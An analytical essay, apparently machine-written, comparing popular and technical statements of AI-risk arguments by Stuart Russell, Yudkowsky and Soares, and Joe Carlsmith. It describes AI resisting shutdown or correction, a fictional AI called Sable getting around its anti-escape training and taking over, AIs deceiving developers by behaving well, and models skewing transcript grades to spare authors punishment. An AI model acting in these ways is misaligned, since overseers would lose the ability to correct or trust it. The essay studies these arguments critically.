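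The book's theorem sets a much higher standard than the TED claim because it compares the machine with others that engineers could have built from the same parts. On stage, Russell said that people are better off with the robot than without it. A machine could pass that test and still be far worse than one of those alternatives. In the book, he added that "we are a long way" from proving such a theorem for highly intelligent machines in the real world. If he had said this at TED, the audience would have been less likely to mistake a result about a toy robot for a solution.

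Russell also stated the existing results more modestly in the 2022 essay. He wrote that a robot solving an assistance game has "non-negative value to humans", given certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. Non-negative value can be zero, so this guarantees only that the robot does no harm on average, which is less than "provably beneficial" and "provably better off" suggest.

The essay is less careful about the off switch. Russell wrote that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has a "non-negative incentive" to let the person switch it off. But that incentive can be negative if the person makes mistakes. Russell mentioned a few paragraphs earlier that researchers can extend the model to imperfectly rational people, but he did not say that this changes the result.

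### Goals that arise in training

The three principles assume that designers can decide a machine's objective. In the book, Russell devoted little more than a paragraph to the possibility that they can't. He wrote that the task is fortunately not to start with a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, because then "we would be toast". He also wrote that it is obviously a bad idea to use methods that guarantee nobody will understand the resulting machine, such as evolving programs by simulated natural selection.

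Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research centre, thought the book relied too much on one picture of how AI would develop. Russell expected progress to require several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in common sense and in planning at many levels. Shah thought powerful systems might come from learning alone. In that case, Russell's approach does not address a serious problem, which researchers call inner alignment: a system trained to achieve one objective may acquire a different goal that happened to produce good results in training, and may pursue that goal in new situations.

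Shah admired much of the book, including Russell's proposal to judge machines by whether they achieve people's objectives. But he objected to the impression that making one robot safe for one person only requires choosing the right objective. He also doubted that anyone could perfectly model how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. A robot that remains uncertain might let people correct its mistakes as they appear, but Shah did not find it obvious that this would be enough.

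The AI industry has developed more as Shah imagined. Companies train large neural networks on text and then adjust them with rewards. Much safety research consists of examining the finished model to find out what it has learned, which is close to the task that Russell was glad nobody faced.

Russell has not conceded that learning alone will be enough. In a January 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he described reasoning models as a combination of language models and older algorithms that work through many possible steps. He thought they were closer to human-level AI than language models alone, but probably still needed new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was a 25 percent chance the breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst. AI has advanced quickly since then.

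Shah's objection holds even if Russell is right about the missing ideas, because a system that needs new ideas to reach human level could still acquire its goals in training.

### "If and only if"

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, contains an overstatement much like the one in his TED talk. According to its first chapter, chapter 16 shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

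Chapter 16 proves this with another version of the hotel booking, in which a robot called Robbie acts for a woman called Harriet. Robbie has a probability density P(*u*) over the booking's possible values to her, *u*. If he books at once, the expected value is

EU(act) = ∫₋∞⁰ P(*u*) *u* d*u* + ∫₀^∞ P(*u*) *u* d*u*

If he asks first, Harriet lets him go ahead when *u* is positive and switches him off when it is negative:

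EU(defer) = ∫₋∞⁰ P(*u*) × 0 d*u* + ∫₀^∞ P(*u*) *u* d*u*

The second integrals are identical. The first integral, which is negative or zero, disappears when Robbie defers. So deferring is never worse than acting, and the two are equal only if Robbie is certain that Harriet won't dislike the booking.

That condition is narrower than the sentence in chapter 1. Robbie gains by deferring only if he thinks he might do harm. In Neth's example, the values are spread evenly from −10 to 90, and deferring gains him 0.5 on average. If they ranged from 10 to 110, he would be just as uncertain about what Harriet wants, but he would gain nothing by deferring because every possible value is positive. The proof also assumes that Harriet never makes a mistake.

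Readers argued about the sentence in a LessWrong thread, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*. One commenter said that such technical language felt "actively deceitful", because the claim is plainly false of machines in general. A designer could reward a machine for shutting itself down, and it would then have a positive incentive to do so even if it knew exactly what people wanted. The commenter also complained that both the textbook and *Human Compatible* repeatedly give the impression that making a machine uncertain in the right way solves the alignment problem.

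Another commenter in the thread suggested a more charitable reading, in which Chapter 16 examines only one incentive in machines that play an assistance game, and that incentive is positive if and only if the machine is uncertain. On this reading, the mathematics is acceptable for an introductory story problem, but the summary is at fault for turning the result into a claim about "a machine" in general.

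The charitable reading is more convincing than the accusation of deception. Someone trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to direct them to a proof that openly states its assumptions. But the charitable reading still needs correcting, since uncertainty alone isn't enough if every possibility is good.

The dispute weakens the explanation that the TED talk overstated the result because of its lay audience and eighteen-minute limit, since a long technical textbook for computer science students also contains an overstatement. In either setting, a sentence that summarizes a result in advance seems to leave out the result's conditions, though students can check them in chapter 16.

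The same edition gave the risk far more prominence. Russell writes that the first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusions. The 2020 edition discussed the problem of misaligned objectives in its opening chapter, in the authors' own voice. A commenter in the thread took this as proof that the campaign to make AI risk respectable had succeeded, and argued that researchers no longer had any excuse for not being candid about the risk.

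### Four hours on the radio

Each of Russell's hour-long Reith broadcasts included questions from the audience, whereas at TED only Anderson asked any. The funding body UKRI supported one of the recordings, and its report on the last lecture, *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), quotes Russell as saying that AI is everywhere in the media, "yet the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few". He recorded that lecture in Newcastle. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), the others took place in Edinburgh, Manchester and London, and the journalist Anita Anand chaired them.

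A socialist party's magazine published a summary of all four, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* (2022).

| Lecture | Main points in the magazine's summary |
|---|---|
| 1. The biggest event in human history | The standard model of AI fails if people give a machine a badly considered objective. General AI could raise everyone's standard of living. |
| 2. AI in warfare | Cheap weapons that choose and kill their own targets would eventually be available to everyone. A ban is achievable. |
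| 3. AI in the economy | General AI is plausible within a few decades and would reduce employment in virtually all sectors. |
| 4. AI: A future for humans | Machines should follow three principles. Companies have reasons both to adopt them and to rush. |

Russell didn't use the phrase "standard model" in the TED talk, where he spoke of a "classical notion" of machines that pursue objectives. In the book, the phrase means building a machine that optimizes a fixed objective supplied by people. Russell pointed out that control engineers similarly minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and economists design policies to maximize welfare or profit. The problem then looks like a general mistake about what it means to build a good system, rather than one specific to robots.

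In the first lecture, he extended this to companies. According to the summary, he discussed the idea of corporations as "profit-maximising algorithms" and said it was silly to blame them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Listeners who found a coffee-fetching robot far-fetched may have found this easier to accept. But the comparison reframes the argument by using a claim about machines to support one about economic policy. A company also has employees, regulators and customers who can object, so its failures are weak evidence about a machine that can disable its own off switch.

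The two middle Reith Lectures cover material that the TED talk left out. In the book, Russell treated weapons and unemployment as misuses of AI, separate from the problem of control. A machine that perfectly satisfied its owner's preferences would make both worse. On a slide in his September 2020 lecture, Russell described problems of misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved". The TED talk did not include this caveat, and its viewers could have supposed that a provably beneficial machine would be beneficial whoever owned it.

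Russell returned to the three principles in the fourth lecture. In the magazine's wording, from what it calls a "quick and sketchy summary", a machine can never assume that people's preferences are fixed and known, and it "must always allow itself to be switched off". The second requirement goes beyond every version of the theorem and contradicts what Russell told Anderson, when he rejected a rule of unconditional obedience because of the five-year-old in the car. The summary probably dropped a condition, since Russell's own writing from these years describes deference as a result of uncertainty and never as an absolute rule.

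### Do social media algorithms make people more extreme?

In the book's first chapter, Russell illustrated the standard model with a failure he believed had already happened. Companies typically design social media algorithms to maximize the chance that a user clicks. The algorithms can do this by showing people what they like. Russell wrote that they can also do it by making people more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote that the consequences "include the resurgence of fascism", and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

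Russell repeated the claim in other settings. A slide from September 2020 is headed "Social media catastrophe". A month before the first Reith broadcast, the journalist Nicola Davis (2021), in *'Yeah, we're spooked'*, reported his view that algorithms manipulate and brainwash users to make their behaviour more predictable. In *The promises and perils of AI*, Pomeroy quotes him saying on a World Economic Forum podcast that algorithms have had "a free pass for far too long".

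Russell was more cautious about the political consequences when writing for scholars. In his 2022 essay, he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism in many countries". He still did not hedge about the mechanism, writing that the algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people and citing a magazine article he had co-written.

In a 2021 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the writer accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm would manipulate people but doubted that existing ones did, because changing a person is difficult and any gain would be small compared with random variation and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The writer also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. For example, an algorithm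 that introduces a user to a video channel gets more clicks without changing the user's values.

Whether an algorithm that maximizes clicks would radicalize readers depends largely on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on 50 percent of moderate articles and 30 percent of extreme ones, while a radicalized reader clicks on 80 percent of extreme ones. An algorithm that maximizes only the next click will show the moderate reader moderate articles, but one that maximizes clicks over years might show extreme ones. If an extreme article radicalizes one moderate reader in a hundred, showing it loses an average of 0.2 clicks now and gains 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 clicks on every later item, so it makes up the loss after 67 items. The algorithm would still have to detect that one-in-a-hundred effect among everything else that changes people's minds.

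Russell includes this condition in the essay, where he refers to the algorithms' "long-term objective", but in the passage in the book he mentions only the probability of a click. A commenter on the forum pointed out that Facebook had experimented with using a method that could plan ahead to decide when to send notifications, but added that a method with no foresight might have worked just as well.

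Early studies gave Russell little support. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) cites research in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism and other research in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers. Alexander also notes that some people thought YouTube's earlier algorithms were much worse.

Larger experiments have since produced more complicated results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. Three months may be too short to reverse the effects of years of use.

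Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw for ten days, which moved their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Switching back had no comparable effect, and people kept following the accounts the algorithm had shown them. Neither switch significantly changed how hostile people felt towards the other side.

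Ranking can therefore influence political attitudes, as Russell believed. But none of these experiments shows that an algorithm learned to make people extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. An algorithm that only promotes posts people react to could have the same effects. The resurgence of fascism has many possible causes, and this evidence does not justify calling it a consequence of click-maximizing code.

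Russell's argument about superintelligence does not depend on the example, which he called "just a foretaste". Even if the example is wrong, a powerful machine with a bad objective is just as dangerous. He uses the example to persuade readers that the problem has already begun. Alexander thought the book made AI risk sound normal partly by building on current worries of this kind. He also thought that Russell knew most of the objections to those worries, but that only careful readers would notice that he did.

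### From better designs to red lines

In his TED talk, Russell considered whether to stop AI research and rejected the idea, saying "I'm not having that" because of the benefits and "because I'm an AI researcher". He expected the market to help. He joked that if a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, that one incident would finish the domestic robot industry, so companies had a huge incentive to solve the problem long before anyone built a superintelligence.

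By the fourth Reith Lecture, according to the magazine's summary, Russell thought companies would want to follow his principles to avoid bad publicity and compensation claims, but would also want to be first. He therefore thought they needed codes of conduct. In February 2026 he described competition as the main obstacle. He told an AI summit in New Delhi that he believed the head of each leading AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). The headline of Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026) is a blunter version of the same warning.

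The joke about the cat helps explain why the market did less than he had hoped. A company loses money if customers see its product fail and it is still in business to be sued, so it has a reason to prevent that kind of failure. An accident that destroys everything the first time it happens gives no one the same incentive beforehand.

Russell also changed how he used proof, from citing what researchers had proved for a simple robot in 2017 to demanding proof from companies in 2026. He told Handelsblatt that companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people before they build AI that matches or exceeds humans. He still maintained that researchers have initial answers and a theoretical framework for building demonstrably beneficial AI, but he did not suggest that companies were using that framework.

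Russell admitted that "safe" is difficult to define for such a general technology. An aeroplane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, whereas an AI system can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposed "behavioral red lines", things that no AI system may do. His examples were copying itself without permission, pretending to be human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A regulator can check compliance with such rules without solving the problem of human preferences. However, the rules guarantee much less than the theorem in chapter 8, since a machine could obey all three and still pursue a disastrous objective.

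Russell denied that he wanted a permanent ban. Asked about an open letter calling for a halt, he said it meant that nobody should build such AI until scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. He thought the acceptable risk of human extinction was probably zero. That is a harder line than he took in 2017, and in practice it might be hard to tell from a ban, because no engineer can prove that a risk is exactly zero. Even the theorem he had hoped for in *Human Compatible* would have provided only "very high probability".

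Russell's language has also become starker. In 2019, he said the march towards superhuman intelligence seemed "unstoppable" and thought success quite unlikely within the next few years. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports on his December 2025 testimony in a lawsuit involving OpenAI, and in its headline he warns that making AI systems more capable doesn't seem sensible.

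## Did Yudkowsky and Soares soften or sharpen their case for the public?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares became politer and more hopeful when they wrote for the public, but they kept their conclusion at nearly full strength. Their earlier writing had few hedges to remove. In a 2022 list for people who already knew the subject, Yudkowsky treated it as nearly certain that AI would kill everyone if the world stayed on its course. The title of their popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same forecast.

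Yudkowsky and Soares changed their argument more than their conclusion. In the book, they say less than before about a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They also ask governments to stop the AI race, whereas Yudkowsky earlier thought one AI developer would have to stop all the others. Many of their qualifications are on the book's companion website.

### Surer before the book

Soares and Yudkowsky had already become more confident in their specialist writing. With two colleagues, they wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), a technical paper on AI that cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. They examined designs for safe shutdown and found none fully satisfactory, according to Longterm Wiki's *Corrigibility Research*. Russell's off-switch game, published a year later, was a rival approach.

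Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task, and its designers also award points for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If shutting down is worth 5 points, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it is worth 15, the machine has a reason to press the button itself. At 10, it has no preference, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

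By 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky was calling the plan to build AI that accepts correction "lethally unworkable". He argued that any system good at pursuing goals will naturally resist correction. Training one to accept it would be like teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception, but he expected the exception to fail on unfamiliar problems.

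A few researchers' failure to find a formula is limited evidence that nobody will find one in time. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still thinks developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he noted that almost nobody had tested the idea experimentally.

*AGI Ruin* contains qualifications, most of them at the start. Yudkowsky wrote that none of the problems was impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He also set a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His forecast assumed that people would have to succeed on the first try, in limited time, with the methods they have.

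The popular book keeps this condition but omits it from the title. Its full thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, concerns a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". In his *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added the condition to the title in square brackets. He agreed with the amended claim, except that he would add "probably" before "dies".

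### The argument in the book

Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, reproduces an outline of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. Its main steps are:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people at everything. Chess and Go programs did not stop at the level of the best human players.
2. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They run a process that adjusts a system's internal numbers until it performs well, and they don't understand the result well enough to choose its values.
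3. Training doesn't fix what a system wants.
4. Those goals will differ from people's, because intelligence does not bring human values with it.
5. Almost any goal gives a superintelligence reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.
6. It would win, and people would get no second try.

The fourth and fifth steps are the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky assumed both in *AGI Ruin* and told anyone unfamiliar with them to find "a different introduction than this one". The popular book provides that introduction. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI as scattered through well over a million words of blog posts, and says the book mostly provides the simple, clear argument that had been missing.

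The argument depends heavily on its third step, the inner alignment problem that Shah raised about *Human Compatible*. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supported this step with the example of human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people only to pass on their genes, yet they invented contraception. He called this the only known case in which such a process had produced general intelligence. A single case shows that training can miss its target, but not how far off a different kind of training will be.

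| Claim | *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Popular book (2025) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands what happens inside AI systems | "giant inscrutable matrices" | Developers grow AI and don't craft it | Kept |
| Training doesn't fix an AI's goals | Argued from evolution | A main step | Kept |
| People get one try | The source of most of the danger | "one shot at the real test" | Kept |
| AI's abilities will grow suddenly | "seem likely" to | Two sentences in the introduction | Mostly dropped |
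| How AI defeats people | Nanotechnology | Engineered viruses, with nanotechnology only afterwards | Example replaced |
| Who stops other developers | One developer with a powerful AI | Governments, by treaty | Replaced |

Yudkowsky and Soares also gave less space to an older thesis, the fragility of value, which holds that an AI with almost all of humanity's values could still ruin the future if it lacked one or two. Yudkowsky moved away from this claim because he had become more pessimistic. Harms quotes his explanation that current methods are too crude to get an AI that close to human values. Yudkowsky now expects an AI to learn goals that look roughly right in training but turn out very differently elsewhere.

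### From despair to a plan

In April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Two months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that there was no plan. He said a plan would require a "pivotal act", in which the first developer to build a powerful AI would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he did not advocate it. He thought an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only buy time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

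In 2023 Yudkowsky began asking governments for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He made the proposal in an article for Time magazine, where he also said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He repeated the proposal in a short TED talk that April, but told the audience he expected that everyone would die anyway. He said he could not predict how a superintelligence would win, just as he could not predict which moves a chess program would use to beat someone.

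The book makes a more detailed proposal, that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. At MIRI's estimate of $30,000 a chip, eight would cost $240,000. That is far more hardware than a hobbyist would own, but far less than the tens of thousands of chips a leading company uses in a training run.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also more hopeful about politics, though no more hopeful about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods. Soares wrote in his announcement of the book, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, that the response to early drafts had given him "a glimmer of hope". BJGP Life's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the pair remain positive that the world can change course, and that they end by quoting C. S. Lewis on how to live under the threat of the atomic bomb.

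### Does the argument need a sudden leap?

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and knew the earlier writing well, thought the book was a step backwards. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she called it "significantly less coherent". Her main example was fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Soares barely introduce and never defend. She thought their claim that people get only one try depends on fast takeoff, because if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems.

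If she is right, Yudkowsky and Soares left out an essential part of their argument when they omitted fast takeoff, but if she is wrong, they left out only a technical detail.

Earlier writing from MIRI differs on how central fast takeoff is to the case. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a simplified version by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, begins with the claim that AI able to do science would vastly outperform people "immediately (or very quickly)". In *AGI Ruin*, however, fast gains are only the fifteenth point, and Yudkowsky traced nearly all the danger to having only one try. He also said, in response to an early version of Collier's review, that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

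Harms defended him by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Space agencies have learned a great deal from earlier missions, but they would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued more specifically that some faults, such as behaving well in order to deceive the developers, appear only in AIs intelligent enough to have them. He guessed that this deception would emerge about halfway through the sequence of faults, so about half of them would first appear after AIs had started hiding things.

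In the comments on Harms's post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument requires an intelligence explosion. She still thought the argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She also doubted that there is a particular level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world, because whether it can depends on how people respond, perhaps with other AIs to help them.

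Collier and Harms ended up closer than they began. Collier accepted that the case might be plausible without a sudden leap, but not certain. Harms agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" superintelligence would kill everyone. This suggests that a sudden leap matters more to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence than to whether there is a danger. Without one, the argument could support Mowshowitz's version of the title, which includes "probably", but not the actual title.

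### What the stories do

Huntington's (2026) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a family medicine journal noted the book's storytelling, analogies and fables. The longest story takes up three chapters. A fictional company, Galvanic, lets its AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique that runs many lines of thought in parallel. Sable works out that it can change itself to gain new skills, and how to get around its training against escaping. It becomes vastly superintelligent only after it controls the planet. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to show that an AI could take over without an intelligence explosion.

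A single story can refute the claim that an AI takeover requires an intelligence explosion, provided every step in the story is feasible. Collier also questioned whether the steps were feasible, because biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do such bioengineering without many slow rounds of experiments.

A story cannot show that AI takeover is likely, let alone inevitable. Penguin's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's story about an AI named Sable "one possible extinction scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that the future could go many different ways, but that these ways "all lead to the same place" once a story like Sable's begins.

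The story is weakest when Galvanic's safeguards fail. Yudkowsky and Soares call the safeguards shallow tricks and Sable's abilities deep. Collier objected that this is "a parable, not an argument", because calling one side shallow and the other deep already decides which will win. Another commenter replied that the book does contain a real argument here, which is that developers have often been surprised when AIs got around their controls and so should expect more surprises. Collier found this more persuasive but didn't think it was the book's argument. It also rests on experience, so it better supports the claim that safeguards will probably fail than the claim that they certainly will.

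Chapter 5 uses a shorter comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people flourish isn't the most efficient way to achieve an AI's strange goals, so the AI wouldn't happen to do it, any more than people happen to build homes with a prime number of stones. They add that they could end the chapter there. The comparison explains indifference well, because nobody has anything against prime numbers. But it works only if an AI's goals have as little to do with people as house-building has to do with primes. Yudkowsky and Soares had to establish that in the earlier steps of their argument. Collier pointed out that developers train today's AIs on human writing, and that when the AIs misbehave, their motives have not looked especially alien.

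The chapter then answers objections, such as that an AI might trade with people or keep them as pets. Soares had answered similar ones in an earlier forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he replied to a point about cows by noting that cars reduced the number of horses. Collier thought some of the book's replies were good but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares could have made them all in 2008.

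### Qualifications on a website

The book's online supplement answers common questions chapter by chapter. According to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the book covers "the entire core argument", and nobody is meant to read the supplement from end to end. Two months before publication, MIRI expected the supplement to have between 150,000 and 300,000 words. That would be two to four times the length of the 256-page book, which has at most 77,000 words at 300 words a page.

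The book's supplement contains several of Yudkowsky and Soares's most important qualifications. In MIRI's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that the technology will kill everyone "with high probability" if the world stays on its current course, and that humanity should build a superintelligence someday. Elsewhere in the supplement, they say that people could keep using existing chatbots under a ban and that they favour exemptions for medical AI. They also say, as they do in the book, that it is hard to predict whether one AI would dominate.

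The supplement's claims about corrigibility are also more qualified. MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* asks whether a smart AI would let its developers change its goals, and answers "No, not by default". Another section is titled "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'". Yudkowsky used neither "by default" nor "usually" when he called corrigibility lethally unworkable in 2022.

Readers see a qualification published online only if they look for it, and there seem to be no public figures on how many of the book's readers do. MIRI encouraged them to go further by offering discussion questions and support for reading groups in its release-day post, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025).

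The limited evidence comes from unusually committed readers. Harms answered Collier's review partly by quoting the supplement. Collier replied in the comments that people should distinguish the best version of MIRI's arguments from the text in front of them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* copied three passages from the supplement to the forum LessWrong because readers there had not thoroughly absorbed the arguments. Its subtitle is a question about where MIRI's high confidence comes from. If regular LessWrong readers needed the supplement to understand the source of that confidence, the book probably doesn't contain the entire core argument.

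*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* finds neither the book nor its supplement convincing. Another review, titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* like the book, finds the online material for chapter 13 more direct than the book itself.

### Badly told, or wrong?

Collier thought that the book misrepresented Yudkowsky and Soares's case and that the case itself was wrong. She wrote that they had made a cogent argument elsewhere, though she disagreed with it, and advised newcomers to read the old blog posts instead.

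The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was "disappointed" for a similar reason. He wrote in a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that he had expected the strongest version of the arguments, even if simplified, but found them worse than that. His main disagreement was with the case itself. He put the risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition, and favoured many smaller measures over a global ban. He thought a ban was extremely unlikely, and that a badly implemented one could let slower developers catch up with the leaders.

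MacAskill also worried about what the public would take from such a strong message. He described a single conversation with a potential donor who took the risk very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but who equated "AI safety" with stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's Time article was largely responsible for this view.

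Other critics were kinder about the book but still rejected its certainty. Collier reports that Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander both recommended it to general readers, though both were much less sure of its main premise. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered the first two parts the best available explanation for lay readers. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares because he sees many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* concluded that the book proves less than it claims.

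In an exchange that Bensinger posted under his reply, Shlegeris complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had centred the book on a claim they failed to justify, when much weaker claims would support most of the same decisions. Bensinger agreed that those weaker claims mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher. They included the claims that AI companies are irresponsible and that governments should monitor computing power. On that view, Yudkowsky and Soares risked losing readers over a less important part of their message.

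*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues that the book's title doesn't express a level of confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares, on this account, assert that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but they don't ask readers to believe this with more than 90 percent probability. But most people will assume that someone who makes a flat prediction is sure of it, and Yudkowsky is sure of this one.

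Another defence rests on the words "current techniques", since the thesis doesn't apply if better methods appear. Harms called this defence "dumb", because what matters is how good the methods will be when somebody builds a superintelligence. Suppose the thesis is certainly true, but there is a 30 percent chance that methods will have improved enough by then to halve the danger. The overall risk is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 percent. That would be more than enough to justify drastic action, but it leaves a 15 percent chance that somebody builds it and not everyone dies.

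MacAskill made the same point. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares consider current safety research insufficient rather than irrelevant, but he could not see how they could be so confident that nothing researchers might do would be enough, even with help from AI and extra time.

The third step of the argument has gained some support since the book appeared. The newsletter Changing Lanes argued in its *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When it reposted the review in 2026, it added a recent Anthropic result that counts against its own view. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would.

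The models seem to have cared about something other than grading accurately, which fits the claim that training can produce goals nobody asked for. But wanting to spare someone punishment is very human. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs come to want things, but also Collier's view that those wants have not been very alien so far.

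## Can a short version keep its probabilities?

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying six probabilities, and a year later he showed all six to an audience of students. His shortest version, three paragraphs long, keeps an overall probability and most of the steps but replaces the six numbers with words such as "plausible". Since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has given interviewers an overall probability with no published calculation behind it. Yoshua Bengio did not base his TED talk on a probability, but he left out an equally important doubt that appears in his paper.

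Short versions of Carlsmith's argument preserved its steps better than the probabilities attached to them. A single overall probability is even easier to repeat, as Hinton's interviews show, but people who hear only that number can't check it.

### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He has since left for the AI company Anthropic. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he planned to help design the character of the company's Claude models.

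Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that AI will seize power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy most of the potential value of humanity's future. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument is about what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

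| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
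| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise applies only if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance that all five premises hold at 5.4 percent, so a short version that quoted only the 40 percent would overstate his estimate more than sevenfold.

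He rounded the product to 5 percent and thought he should probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. He did not trust the result much. When he entered deliberately low and high estimates, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith also worried that the number of premises could affect the answer. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent cannot reach an overall probability above 53 percent with six premises, or above 35 percent with ten. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent. This is weak reassurance, because he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

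Splitting the argument into steps lets other people see where they disagree. Rohin Shah entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He later revised this to about 4 percent because he thought he had put the fourth premise too low. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. Nate Soares expected powerful AI much sooner than Carlsmith did.

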